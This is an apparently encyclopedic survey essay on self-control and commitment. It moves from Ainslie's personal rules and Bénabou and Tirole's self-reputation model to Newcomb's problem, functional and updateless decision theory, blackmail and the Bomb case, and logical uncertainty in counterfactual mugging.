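The systematic review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* (2019) counted four experiments on linking, three with positive results. One was a later study by Hofmeyr, Ainslie and others, who used conditions like Kirby and Guastello's. Participants discounted less when the experimenters suggested a link between the choices, and less still when they imposed one. But Ainslie, who had worked on this study himself, and his colleagues judged that both it and Kirby and Guastello's study had methodological faults too serious to support any claim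 that linking had been observed in people.

They ran a new experiment with 230 students at Georgia State University. Each student made 70 choices between a smaller sum and a larger one paid 28 days later, and one decision was drawn at random for possible payment. Some students made single choices. Others faced two or three choices at a time, with payment dates 35 days apart, and either chose separately or had to make the same choice throughout. Because people may discount large sums less steeply than small ones, the experimenters also varied the amounts, along with the delay before the first payment. They report strong support for the hypothesis that students linked their choices when they could.

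Stein and Madden instead held the total reward constant. They asked 252 people online to choose between a hypothetical $500 now and $1,000 later, paid as a lump sum or in three or nine instalments. Participants were willing to wait longer when the money came in instalments, and longest with nine. The adding-up formula predicted their answers fairly closely, although a stricter test did not show that its errors were negligible.

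Both experiments support the arithmetic in the table better than they support Ainslie's claim about lapses. In Stein and Madden's study, one choice fixed the whole series. Even the students who could choose separately made all their choices in one sitting, so they did not have to predict what they would do weeks later. Kirby and Guastello's participants did have to predict their later choices, and only a third of them switched without prompting. When Bénabou and Tirole surveyed the evidence in 2004, no experiment had directly tested whether the fear of losing faith in oneself sustains a rule.

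### Whether evidence about tomorrow is a reason to abstain today

Bratman objects that even if today's choice is a good guide to tomorrow's, this gives the person no reason to abstain today. A drink tonight may show that he is likely to drink tomorrow, but refusing it to avoid that bad news does not make him less likely to drink tomorrow.

An experiment by the psychologists Quattrone and Tversky shows how easily people confuse causing an outcome with producing evidence of it. Participants held a hand in very cold water. Those who believed that tolerating the pain was a sign of a healthy heart kept it in longer, and those who believed it was a sign of a bad heart took it out sooner. Neither response could affect their hearts. If abstaining now is likewise only evidence of abstaining later, a personal rule is a form of self-deception, unless such evidence can be a reason to act. Evidential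 decision theorists hold that it can, and causal decision theorists deny it.

Ainslie replies that a person's prediction of his own behaviour is one of its causes. The condition of the heart is already fixed when the hand goes into the water, but the drinker has not yet decided whether to drink tomorrow, and his decision will depend partly on whether he expects to stay sober afterwards. A lapse today lowers that expectation and gives him less reason to abstain tomorrow. In the numerical example, the man again compares 60 with 50 on day 2. If he no longer believes that he will wait on later occasions, nothing outweighs the extra 10, and he takes the 60.

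This answers Bratman if the later self loses confidence after a lapse, but it is not obvious why he should. Somebody who knows his own tastes perfectly learns nothing from giving in. On day 2 he could forgive himself and resume the rule, and if he foresees this today, he has no reason to fear a lapse. Bénabou and Tirole mention this renegotiation with oneself as a weakness of models in which the agent knows how impatient he is.

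Another difficulty arises if the man knows that the series ends on day 6. On that day he has no later choice to protect, so he takes the 60 whatever he has done before. He then takes it on every earlier occasion too, by the same backward reasoning that defeats Schelling's instalments.

### Reputation with oneself

Bénabou and Tirole explain why a lapse should matter by assuming that people do not know how strong their own will is. They find Ainslie "elusive" on this point but think his remarks suggest this kind of uncertainty. In their model, a person discovers the strength of his will only during a craving, and afterwards he remembers what he did but not how intense the craving was. They cite studies in which patients' later assessments of painful medical procedures differed systematically from their reports at the time.

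The model covers two days. Each morning the person either indulges at once or tries to abstain. If he tries, a craving comes in the afternoon, and he either holds out or gives in. Suppose holding out brings a benefit of 17, giving in after a morning's abstinence brings 9, and indulging from the start brings 8. Holding out also causes discomfort of 6, but during the craving it feels like 7.5 to a strong-willed person and 8.5 to a weak-willed one. The benefit of holding out is 17 − 9 = 8 more than that of giving in, so if only that day mattered, the strong-willed person would hold out and the weak-willed one would give in.

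On the second morning, trying is worth 17 − 6 = 11 to a strong-willed person and 9 to a weak-willed one. Indulging is worth 8, but temptation makes it feel like 10. The person therefore tries only if he thinks there is at least a 50% chance that his will is strong. If he remembers giving in the day before, he concludes that his will is weak, doesn't try, and gets 8 instead of the 9 he would have got by trying.

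The remembered lapse thus costs a weak-willed person 1. On the first afternoon, holding out feels worse than giving in by only 8.5 − 8 = 0.5, so he has reason to hold out if the chance that he would remember a lapse is more than one half. In general, the condition is

c/β − (B − b) < δλ(b − a),

where c is the cost of the craving, β is the weak-willed person's strength of will, B, b and a are the benefits of holding out, giving in and indulging from the start, λ is the chance of remembering a lapse, and δ is the ordinary discount from one day to the next. The example sets δ at 1.

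The person's initial confidence also matters. If he thinks he has at least an even chance of being strong-willed, he holds out on the first day whether or not he is. If he puts the chance at 0.4 and would certainly remember a lapse, a weak-willed person cannot hold out every time. If he did, a good first day would be no evidence of a strong will, and he would not try on the second. In equilibrium, the weak-willed person holds out on the first day two times in three, so a good day raises his confidence to 0.5. If his initial confidence is much lower, he does not try even on the first day.

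Outside control can prevent confidence from growing. If strict parents force someone to behave on the first day, he learns nothing about his will. If his confidence began at 0.4, it is still 0.4 the next morning, and he gives up without trying, although he might have learned to trust himself if they had let him choose.

Bénabou and Tirole's model supports Ainslie's reply to Bratman, because in it a lapse changes what the person does later. The model also makes a personal rule resemble reputation. The weak-willed person holds out to avoid a worse second day, and he would have no reason to if he were certain to forget the lapse. Unlike ordinary reputation, the rule requires no outside observer, but the person must be unsure how strong his will is. If he knew exactly, he would have no reputation with himself to protect.

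### Excuses and exceptions

In the four-choice example, the man would most like to take the 60 today and wait on the other three occasions, which he values at 114.2, compared with 104.2 for waiting every time. An excuse seems to make this possible. If today is his birthday, giving in is poor evidence of what he will do on ordinary days, so he can still expect to keep the rule. But if he finds an equally good excuse on each later occasion, he ends up with four payments of 60. Thinking about the series can even make him more likely to give in today, if he counts on future restraint to make up for it.

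Ainslie and colleagues borrow Schelling's example of a smoker who promises to pay a fine whenever her friends or family catch her smoking, then arranges solitary trips out of town so she can smoke undetected. Schelling thought that difficulties like this explain why most addicts achieve stable abstinence only after several failures, since they have to learn from experience how to design rules without loopholes.

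Allowing no exceptions also has drawbacks. Bénabou and Tirole extend their model to include both ordinary days and days when abstaining is harder, because of illness, say, or a family occasion. They find four basic patterns of behaviour.

| Rule | Strong-willed person | Weak-willed person |
|---|---|---|
| **Impulsive** | Holds out on ordinary days only | Always gives in |
| **Flexible** | Holds out on ordinary days only | Holds out on ordinary days only |
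| **Bright line** | Always holds out | Holds out on ordinary days only |
| **Compulsive** | Always holds out | Always gives in |

The flexible rule is often the best of the four, but it works only if the person later remembers honestly which days were really hard. He can then excuse lapses on those days without losing confidence. The rule fails if he can always persuade himself that a day was hard. Weak-willed people then lose self-control on ordinary days because they can explain a lapse away, while strong-willed people may become more rigid because a justified lapse looks to them like an unjustified one.

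Under the compulsive rule, a strong-willed person may abstain even when abstaining does him more harm than good, because he fears appearing weak to himself. Bénabou and Tirole give the miser, the workaholic and the anorexic as examples. In the model, such people have the same bias towards the present as everyone else, although they seem to care too much about the future. Some of them would be better off if they could forget their lapses.

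A person can guard against excuses by keeping a diary, although nothing forces him to keep it honestly. Bénabou and Tirole show that a diary can still help if making up a convincing false entry takes enough effort. He then writes an entry only when he held out, so the next day he treats a blank page as a sign that he gave in. A rule against looking for excuses can work in a similar way, because he will take remembering that he looked for one as a sign that he had none.

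*Unbreakable Resolutions as an Effective Tactic for Self-Control* (2021) recommends a stricter approach, drawing lessons from Mahatma Gandhi and a nineteenth-century Prussian prince. It attributes the success of unbroken resolutions partly to the way people discount delayed rewards. On Ainslie's account, a perfect record raises the stakes of every choice, but it also means that a lapse does more damage. Bénabou and Tirole cite psychologists who found that zero-tolerance beliefs often backfire, because even a minor breach can cause a general collapse of self-control. Some people limit the damage by setting aside what Ainslie calls "lapse districts". For example, a man may decide that he is hopeless about food, so that overeating does not shake his confidence in his ability to work, but he then has little reason to try to eat less.

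## Choosing a policy instead of an act

Personal rules do not help the traveller in the desert, who makes his promise only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the standard view that an agent's beliefs and desires completely determine what she chooses on any occasion. In town, the traveller believes he is safe and wants to keep his money, so he does not pay.

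Some decision theorists think he should compare policies instead of individual acts, and follow the policy that looks best from his position before the rescue. A policy is a rule that fixes an action for every situation he might face. The argument for choosing this way starts from a puzzle about a predictor.

### Newcomb's problem

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent who faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right in 99% of similar cases has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she forecast that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Robert Nozick introduced this puzzle to philosophers in 1969.

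An agent who follows evidential decision theory takes only the opaque box, because she treats her choice as evidence about what it contains. If she takes only that box, she can be 99% confident that it is full, so the expected value of one-boxing is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both, the opaque box is probably empty, and the expected value of two-boxing is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

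Under causal decision theory, she counts only what her choice would cause, and her choice cannot change what is already in the box. If p is the probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is, so she takes both boxes. The predictor can follow this reasoning, so she usually leaves with $1,000.

The evidential theorist does worse in the smoking lesion problem. A lesion makes people enjoy smoking and gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. The causal theorist smokes, but the evidential theorist refuses because smoking would be a sign that she has the lesion. Like the people who kept their hands in cold water as a sign of a healthy heart, she gives something up for good news about a condition she cannot affect.

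Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the smoking lesion problem is contrived, since the agent has to be ignorant of her own desires, but they use it to draw a contrast with Newcomb's problem. A causal theorist who could bind herself in advance would gladly commit to taking one box, provided the predictor had not yet made the forecast, because the predictor responds to what she is going to do. She would refuse to commit to not smoking, because the lesion does not depend on what she is going to do and the commitment would do nothing for her health.

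### What each theory holds fixed

Both kinds of theorist choose the act a with the highest expected utility,

EU(a) = Σⱼ P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) · U(oⱼ),

where x is what the agent has observed, the oⱼ are the possible outcomes and U gives their utilities. The term P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) is the probability of outcome oⱼ on the supposition that she does a. The theorists disagree about how to make that supposition.

Evidential theorists use P(oⱼ | x, a), the ordinary probability of the outcome given the act. Causal theorists use P(oⱼ | x, do(a)), where "do" means setting the act to a and recalculating only what the act causes. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third rule, functional decision theory. The agent treats her choice as the output of a fixed function F, which takes her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. In simplified notation, she uses P(oⱼ | do(F(x) = a)). She supposes that F returns a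 and recalculates everything that depends on this output, including other people's forecasts of it.

The observation x is now inside F, which means the agent treats what she sees as an input to her decision function and does not use it to rule out situations she might have been in instead. Wei Dai built updateless decision theory around this idea in 2009. An updateless agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility according to her earlier beliefs, then does what that policy prescribes for her situation. A draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Levinstein and Soares, describes functional decision theory as a generalisation of Dai's theory.

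| Theory | What the agent supposes | What may change with the supposition | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidential** | "I learn that I do a" | Anything correlated with the act | What she has observed |
| **Causal** | "My act is set to a" | The effects of the act | Everything earlier, including forecasts |
| **Functional** | "My decision function returns a" | Acts, forecasts and copies that depend on the function | Mere statistical correlates |
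| **Updateless** | "I follow this whole policy" | Results in every situation the policy covers | Her beliefs from before the observation |

*The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, an online essay that maps these theories, points out that the updateless row addresses a different question from the other three. Updatelessness determines the standpoint from which an agent evaluates her options, but she still needs a rule for what to suppose. An agent can therefore be both updateless and evidential.

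The essay also distinguishes updateless choice from resolute choice. McClennen's resolute chooser takes new information into account but carries out a plan he adopted earlier, whereas an updateless agent needs no earlier plan. For example, a traveller who has never thought about deserts can still work out, in town, which policy would have been best.

### Predictions, copies and later selves

Functional decision theory relies on the claim that a forecast can depend on a later choice. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly and someone enters 6288 + 1048 into each, both show 7336. Neither affects the other. They agree because they compute the same function, so anyone who reads one display learns what the other shows. If both calculators are also pink, that is a coincidence, and replacing one with a green calculator would not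 change the colour of the other.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the first kind of connection subjunctive dependence. It covers three relations that matter for commitment. An exact copy of the agent computes the same function elsewhere, a good predictor works out the function's output before the agent does, perhaps by modelling the agent, and the agent's later self computes the function when the time comes to act. When the agent asks what would follow if the function returned something else, the output has to change in all these places at once. This requires no signal back in time, just as two calculators can give the same answer without being connected.

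Errors weaken the connection, as when a calculator has a fault or a predictor's model of the agent is crude. The source of the predictor's accuracy matters more. Someone may forecast choices fairly well from a correlated trait, such as age or occupation, without working out how the agent decides. Her forecast would then be the same even if the agent's function returned something else, so a functional decision theorist would treat it like the lesion.

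### The hitchhiker in town

Let the rescue be worth V to the traveller and the payment cost him c. Suppose that the driver correctly forecasts what he will do in town with probability q, whichever policy he has, and gives a lift only to people she expects to pay. A traveller with a policy of paying gets the lift with probability q, so the policy is worth q(V − c). One with a policy of keeping the money gets it only if the driver makes a mistake, so his policy is worth (1 − q)V. Paying is the better policy if

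q(V − c) > (1 − q)V, that is, q > V/(2V − c).

With V = $1,000,000 and c = $1,000, the threshold is about 0.50025, so the driver's predictions need to be only slightly better than a coin toss. The threshold is this low because the rescue is worth so much more than the payment. If the payment were half the value of the rescue, the threshold would be two-thirds. At 99% accuracy, the policy of paying is worth $989,010 and the policy of keeping the money is worth $10,000.

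Once he is in town, a causal theorist holds the rescue fixed and compares V − c with V, so he keeps the money. An evidential theorist also keeps it, because he already knows he is in town, and given that, paying would indicate only that he is $1,000 poorer. The functional theorist pays because when he imagines keeping the money, he imagines his decision function returning "keep" for a traveller in town, and in that case the driver would probably have left him behind. The updateless agent pays because he still compares $989,010 with $10,000.

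This is logical enforcement, and it works only if the driver's forecast depends on the traveller's decision function. Parfit's traveller blushes because he has worked out what he will do in town, so his blush depends on that function. A driver who picked up only men in ties might predict payment just as accurately, but the traveller's paying her in town would not help explain why she rescued him.

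Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the same choice arises in Newcomb's problem if both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1 million in the second box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Many people who would pay the driver would take both boxes here, although in both cases the predictor gives a benefit only to people she expects to give up $1,000 afterward. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the difference to presentation, since the driver has saved the traveller's life and keeping the money feels like a betrayal. They also note that an evidential theorist would pay for a blindfold in this version, because if she could not see the boxes, she would take only the second one, and the predictor would fill it.

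### A debt from a coin toss that went the other way

The traveller in town has already been rescued, whereas the agent in counterfactual mugging is asked to pay for a benefit that he has not received and never will. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, provided she predicts that he would have paid her $100 on tails. If it lands tails, as it has here, she asks him for the $100.

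Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. These figures assume a perfect predictor, but paying is the better policy as long as she is right more than 50.5% of the time. Once the coin has landed tails, paying costs $100 and brings nothing. An agent who takes the result into account refuses, whether he reasons causally or evidentially. The updateless agent pays, and so does a functional decision theorist who treats "tails" as an input to his decision function.

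Gauthier's original test does not support paying here, because an agent who pays on tails is worse off than if he had never committed himself, like the unlucky farmer in the earlier example. The case for paying rests entirely on the policy's value before the toss, so it also depends on how far back the agent should go in choosing which of his past beliefs to judge the policy by. This is harder to settle if the "coin" is a mathematical fact that he could have worked out.

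### Two kinds of blackmail

Policies can also protect an agent against threats. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Elias Schmied describes a predictor who knows someone's embarrassing secret and demands $100 to keep it. She loses a little by making the threat, so she makes it only if she expects the victim to pay.

Suppose that publication would be as bad for the victim as losing $1,000, that the blackmailer correctly predicts whether he would pay with probability q, and that she threatens him if and only if she expects him to pay. A policy of paying costs him 100q dollars on average. A policy of refusing costs him 1,000(1 − q) dollars on average, because she threatens him only when her prediction is wrong. Refusing is the better policy if q is above 10/11, or about 0.91, and paying is better if q is lower. Once the threat has arrived, a causal or evidential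 theorist pays $100 to avoid losing $1,000. The functional theorist refuses if q is above 10/11, even though the blackmailer's prediction was wrong this time and he bears the full loss.

In what Yudkowsky and Soares call XOR blackmail, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor knows whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of two things holds: there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. Once she has the letter, paying would be good news, because it would mean there are no termites, so an evidential theorist pays. But her choice does not affect whether she has termites. If their probability is p, a policy of paying costs her an extra $1,000 × (1 − p) on average and does nothing to prevent the damage. Causal and functional theorists refuse, as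 would an evidential theorist who had settled her policy before the letter came.

| | Newcomb's problem | Hitchhiker in town | Mugging, after tails | Threat from a good predictor | XOR letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Causal** | Takes both | Keeps the money | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
| **Evidential** | Takes one | Keeps the money | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| **Functional** | Takes one | Pays | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |

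### Cooperation between copies

If two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma run the same decision function on the same information, they will make the same choice. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent playing against a psychological twin in another room. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal theorist defects, because her choice does not affect her twin's and defecting gains her $1,000 whatever the twin does. Her twin does the same, so each gets $1,000. A functional theorist asks what would follow if their shared reasoning ended in "cooperate". Both would then cooperate, so she cooperates and gets $1,000,000. An evidential theorist also cooperates, because her own cooperation is evidence that her twin will cooperate.

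Douglas Hofstadter had reached a similar conclusion in 1983 and called it superrationality. He argued that if reasoning alone determines an answer, all ideal reasoners in the same position will find it. In a symmetric game, they can therefore ignore the outcomes in which their choices differ and pick the best of the rest.

*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) extends this to games in which the players' positions differ, provided that nobody is indifferent between two outcomes. Fourny assumes that the players would predict each other correctly whatever they did, and repeatedly eliminates any outcome that gives a player less than she could guarantee herself among those that remain. With the payoffs used earlier for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can guarantee herself 0 by defecting, which eliminates the two outcomes where somebody gets −1. Only mutual cooperation and mutual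 defection remain, so cooperating now guarantees 2, and mutual defection is eliminated too. Fourny proves that at most one outcome survives (in some games, none does) and that no other outcome is better for both players than the surviving one.

Few real opponents are copies of the agent. Suppose that the other player's choice comes from the same computation as hers with probability s, and that otherwise he chooses independently. If their choices come from the same computation, cooperating gives her 2 and defecting gives her 0. If he chooses independently, defecting gains her 1 whatever he does. She should therefore cooperate if 2s > 1 − s, which means s must be more than one third. With the twin's dollar payoffs, a probability of one in a thousand is enough, because mutual cooperation is worth so much more than the gain from defecting.

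If two strangers each cooperate 95% of the time for unrelated reasons, they will usually make the same choice, but neither would change if the other did, so a functional theorist who knew this would defect. Even careful reasoners may reason differently, as causal and functional theorists do. Hofstadter's argument assumes that there is one answer for all of them to find.

*Anthropic decision theory*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes "self-confirming linkings". These are beliefs about how agents' decisions are connected, and they become true if the agents hold them. Such a belief may help when all the agents can come to share it, but an agent who holds it alone can still be exploited.

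The same limit applies to one person at different times. The man in the earlier example would like to take 60 today and wait for 100 on later occasions. His later selves closely resemble him, but they won't necessarily choose as he does, because each knows what day it is. One decision function can return "take it" for today and "wait" for every other day. The rule is safe only if his reasoning does not treat today as special.

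### The literature on binding

Philosophers have discussed some of the same questions under the name of binding. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004), Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She wants as much apple as possible, but she wants even more to stay in Eden, and she will have to leave if she takes infinitely many pieces. Taking one more piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one, so she has reason to take each piece, whatever she does about the others. She takes them all and loses Eden. If she could bind herself to stop after the first million, she would have plenty of apple and could stay. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argue that this outcome does not count against standard decision theory, because it happens only to agents who cannot bind themselves.

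Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this defence has surprising implications elsewhere in decision theory and suggests rejecting it. For example, it would excuse the causal theorist who leaves Newcomb's problem with $1,000, since she too would have bound herself if she could. Meacham also developed an alternative, cohesive decision theory, which Schmied summarises as "do as you would have bound yourself to do" and considers the closest academic relative of functional decision theory.

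Schmied proposes removing binding from the theory of rational choice. He notes that everybody agrees on the value of committing in advance to refuse the blackmailer. One could therefore make a single general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made this "great commitment" pays the driver, even if she still thinks that paying is irrational. Decision theory would then study which acts are rational, and "commitment theory" would study what the great commitment covers.

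Schmied claims that choosing a policy instead of an act gives the same practical advice as functional decision theory, without its claims about what is rational or about influence on the past. The match is not exact. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a causal theorist who could change how she decides would do so for future predictions, but would keep reasoning causally about predictions already made. Schmied answers that this hardly matters for humans, because nobody has predicted them accurately enough for the difference to show.

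The larger difficulty is whether anyone can make the commitment. Kavka's toxin drinker has every reason to want it, but on Kavka's view he cannot form it. Schmied regards the commitment as a psychological change, a kind of loyalty to one's past self, and grants that how far people can carry it is an empirical question. If breaking it would make the agent hate herself, as in his own illustration, then guilt helps keep her to it and the commitment no longer holds by logic alone. Schmied himself does not accept the proposal as a final account. He thinks anyone who tries to justify these choices will end up making metaphysical claims after all.

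### Whether richer agents choose better

Yudkowsky and Soares defend their theory mainly by its results. Agents who follow it leave Newcomb's problem with more money and get out of the desert. They also argue that if it is rational to commit to an act in advance, it should be rational to predictably act as if one had committed.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a journal, rejects this standard in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He holds that when both boxes are transparent, the rational choice is to take both, because this guarantees $1,000 more. He grants that nearly all who irrationally take one box get a million dollars, while most who rationally take both get $1,000. On his view, the predictor offers the two groups boxes with different contents, and each agent should choose the best option available to her. Parfit takes the same position about the traveller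 who pays.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a problem can reward bad reasoning. A predictor might give money only to people who always choose the alphabetically first option, but this would be no argument for choosing that way. They think Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor responds to what the agent will do, however she decides, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box.

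The causal theorist can also appeal to dominance, the principle that one should never choose an option if another is better whatever the state of the world. Whatever the boxes contain, two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this comparison holds the forecast fixed while the choice varies, which is the step they dispute. If the forecast varies with the choice, one-boxing is better. Each argument therefore persuades only people who accept its premise, whether that is comparing the options causally or judging an act by how people disposed to perform it tend to fare.

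The choice of a general way of deciding also depends on how often such problems arise. A commenter on Schwarz's blog claims that people play games like Newcomb's problem all the time, since much everyday cooperation has this form, and rarely meet games designed to punish one-boxers. If so, being disposed to one-box is beneficial in practice, but Schwarz can accept this without agreeing that the act of one-boxing is rational.

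### The Bomb case

The philosopher William MacAskill described a case with higher stakes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. In Schmied's adaptation, the last person in the universe has to take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box will cover her living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box contains a bomb, which she can see and which will burn her to death if she takes that box. A predictor, long dead, put the bomb there if he forecast that she would choose the right-hand box on seeing a bomb in the left. Otherwise he put nothing in the left-hand box. His forecasts had a one in a trillion trillion chance of being wrong.

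Suppose death would be a loss of D for her and cleaning up a loss of c. Before the predictor made his forecast, the expected loss was about D/10²⁴ from a policy of taking the left-hand box and about c from a policy of taking the right-hand box. The first policy is better unless death is more than 10²⁴ times as bad as cleaning. Under functional decision theory, she should therefore take the bomb. Schmied reports that Schwarz calls this recommendation "insane" and that MacAskill considers it a decisive objection to the theory.

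Defenders reply that someone with this policy will almost never see a bomb. They say the critics judge the policy by the one occasion in a trillion trillion on which it fails, and ignore all the others on which she avoids the cleaning. But the woman in front of the boxes already knows that it has failed this time.

Some defenders suggest that she may be a simulation the predictor is running to make his forecast, in which case choosing the left-hand box would spare the real person. This gives her a causal reason to do so, but only if the predictor uses simulations. Schmied left simulation out of his version because he thought the example didn't need it.

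Other defenders deny that she is trying to change the past. In the comments on Schmied's post, one of them quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who distinguishes changing the past from controlling it. On this view, her decision settles what was always true about the forecast, much as a choice in a deterministic world settles the future without changing it. This may explain how an earlier forecast can depend on a later choice. It helps less if she can already see the bomb, because she can now make the forecast depend on her choice only by proving it wrong.

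The traveller who pays does what the driver expected, but the woman who takes the bomb does the opposite of what the predictor expected, as does the victim who refuses to pay a blackmailer. One could therefore accept the argument for paying the driver and reject the argument for taking the bomb, by keeping to a policy only when this fits the forecast that has evidently been made. But such an agent would also give in once a threat had arrived, so a good predictor would know that threatening her was worthwhile.

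MacAskill suggests evaluating acts, dispositions and rules separately by their effects, a view Schmied calls "Global CDT". It may then be best to be disposed to take the left-hand box but to actually take the right-hand one. MacAskill therefore thinks that functional decision theory "is not playing the same game" as its supposed rivals. Its defenders want one standard for both acts and dispositions. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, part of a long exchange between a critic and a defender called Heighn, puts first among their disagreements the question of whether what it is rational to do can differ from what kind of agent it is rational to be.

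### Supposing that a fixed computation came out differently

Functional decision theory also has a problem that does not depend on intuitions about bombs. The agent has to ask what would follow if her decision function returned something else. But a function that returns "pay" for a given input does so by logical necessity, so supposing that it returns "keep" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 3159. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossibles, and decision theorists also call them logical counterfactuals. Ordinary logic is no help in evaluating them, because anything follows from a contradiction.

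Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of functional decision theory compared with causal decision theory is that it lacks a satisfactory account of how facts depend on the outputs of functions. Their formal version gives definite answers when the agent is given a graph of these dependencies. Researchers can work out causal graphs from observation and experiment, but nobody has a comparable method for these wider graphs. Yudkowsky and Soares describe finding one as perhaps the largest open problem in studying the theory.

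Yudkowsky and Soares found that the agent cannot avoid the difficulty by asking what would happen if it used a different decision function, even though using a different one is at least possible. The predictor forecasts the output of the agent's actual function. To get the right answer in Newcomb's problem, the agent would therefore have to imagine the predictor treating the actual function as if it behaved like the substitute, which brings back the same impossible supposition.

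They answer the objection by arguing that people can reason this way. Mathematicians explore what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. People also notice when others are predicting them and take this into account. But the mathematician does not know which supposition is impossible, while an agent who understands her own decision function may be almost certain what it will return.

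The theory's recommendation depends on the graph. In the hitchhiker's case, the traveller pays if the graph connects the driver's forecast to the traveller's decision function, but keeps the money if it treats the forecast as a separate fact that merely tends to match his choice. The connection fairly clearly belongs in the graph when the forecast comes from an exact copy or a faithful simulation. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general procedure for deciding whether to include it when the forecast comes from a driver who glances at a stranger's face.

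## Whether a commitment should survive new information

An updateless agent judges its policies by its prior, the beliefs it held earlier. This makes the agent dependable, because nothing it learns can change its choice of policy. But if the prior was badly mistaken, the agent keeps acting on the mistake even after it knows better.

An agent may learn an observed fact, such as how a coin landed, after giving each possible result a probability. It may also learn a mathematical truth that it could have worked out earlier but had not. Or it may learn of a possibility that had never occurred to it, as when someone halfway through a board game discovers a rule she did not know about. She had not given the rule any probability, even a low one, so her plan does not cover it.

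### A digit of pi in place of the coin

Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging uses the 10,000th decimal digit of pi instead of a coin. She asks the agent for $100 if the digit is even, and if it is odd she rewards an agent who would have paid. The agent has not worked out the digit and thinks odd and even equally likely, so a policy of paying looks as good to him as it did with the coin. He then calculates that the digit is 8, and the predictor asks for her $100. He now knows that the digit could not have been odd, whereas a coin that landed tails could have landed heads.

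An online post, *Should logical probabilities be updateless too*, argues for paying anyway. Suppose someone has to write a program that will face this predictor, and he can't compute the digit but the program can. Choosing whether the program pays when asked amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If he would take that bet on a coin, he should take it here. The program must then pay even when the answer is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

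Much depends on how the predictor works out what the agent would have done. With a coin, she can run a copy of him and show it tails. With a digit, suppose the true answer is odd. If she asks the copy for $100 and lets it calculate the digit itself, it finds that the digit is odd, realises that it must be a copy, and pays. An agent who pays only when his calculation comes out odd therefore wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses nothing if it is even. But if she gives the copy the false result "even", the copy refuses and he gets nothing.

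One reader of the post concluded that the case is not well defined, because nobody can verify that an odd digit is even. Another noted that a false premise can be used to prove both that the agent pays and that he refuses, and suggested that the predictor should believe whichever conclusion has the much shorter proof. A critic of this idea asked why an agent should lose money merely because the digit has a short proof.

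Readers also disagreed about whether mathematical ignorance differs from other kinds of ignorance. One imagined a safe that opens with the solution to a mathematical problem. To someone who cannot solve the problem, not knowing what is in the safe feels just like not knowing the solution. Another replied that when the agent sees tails, he learns only which of several possible situations he is in, and he had weighed all of them when he chose his policy. If he sees a proof that the digit is even, he learns that one of those situations was never possible, which changes the value of the whole policy. This reader thought the agent should probably not pay.

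*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, a report on discussions held in 2013, holds that a "stupid" agent who can't compute the digit should agree to pay. A "smart" agent who already knew that the digit was even would never have adopted a policy of paying. The answer therefore depends on how much mathematics the agent knew at the moment from which he judges the policy, and the puzzle doesn't specify that moment.

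Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* raises the same question about an agreement between two parties who will share an AI system. They can commit now to how much weight the system gives each party's aims, but the weights will probably look wrong once they know the relevant mathematical facts, such as which combinations of results are achievable. Or they can let the system set the weights later, when it knows more, but by then one party may have learned that it has no need to compromise.

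### What an agent gives up by learning, and by refusing to

Martín Soto, who has worked with the decision theorist Abram Demski on updatelessness about logic, argues that every way of handling such discoveries involves a trade-off. He is responding to people who expect very capable AI systems to avoid conflict simply by being updateless.

Soto begins by noting that someone who knows more can usually choose better, and that learning a digit of pi may help with other problems. But an agent who lets the digit influence whether he pays will refuse when it is even, and so forfeit the $10,000 he would have received if it had been odd.

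The same thing happens in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Suppose a driver gets 0 if she dares and the other swerves, −1 if she swerves and the other dares, and −10 if both dare. If she watches the other car and responds to it, she never crashes. But an opponent who knows this will dare, and she gets −1. If she were certain to dare whatever she saw, he might swerve.

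She would face the same problem if she learned everything first and decided afterwards which information to use, Soto argues. Her opponent can exploit that decision if it depends on what she has learned, and if it doesn't, she is ignoring the information after all.

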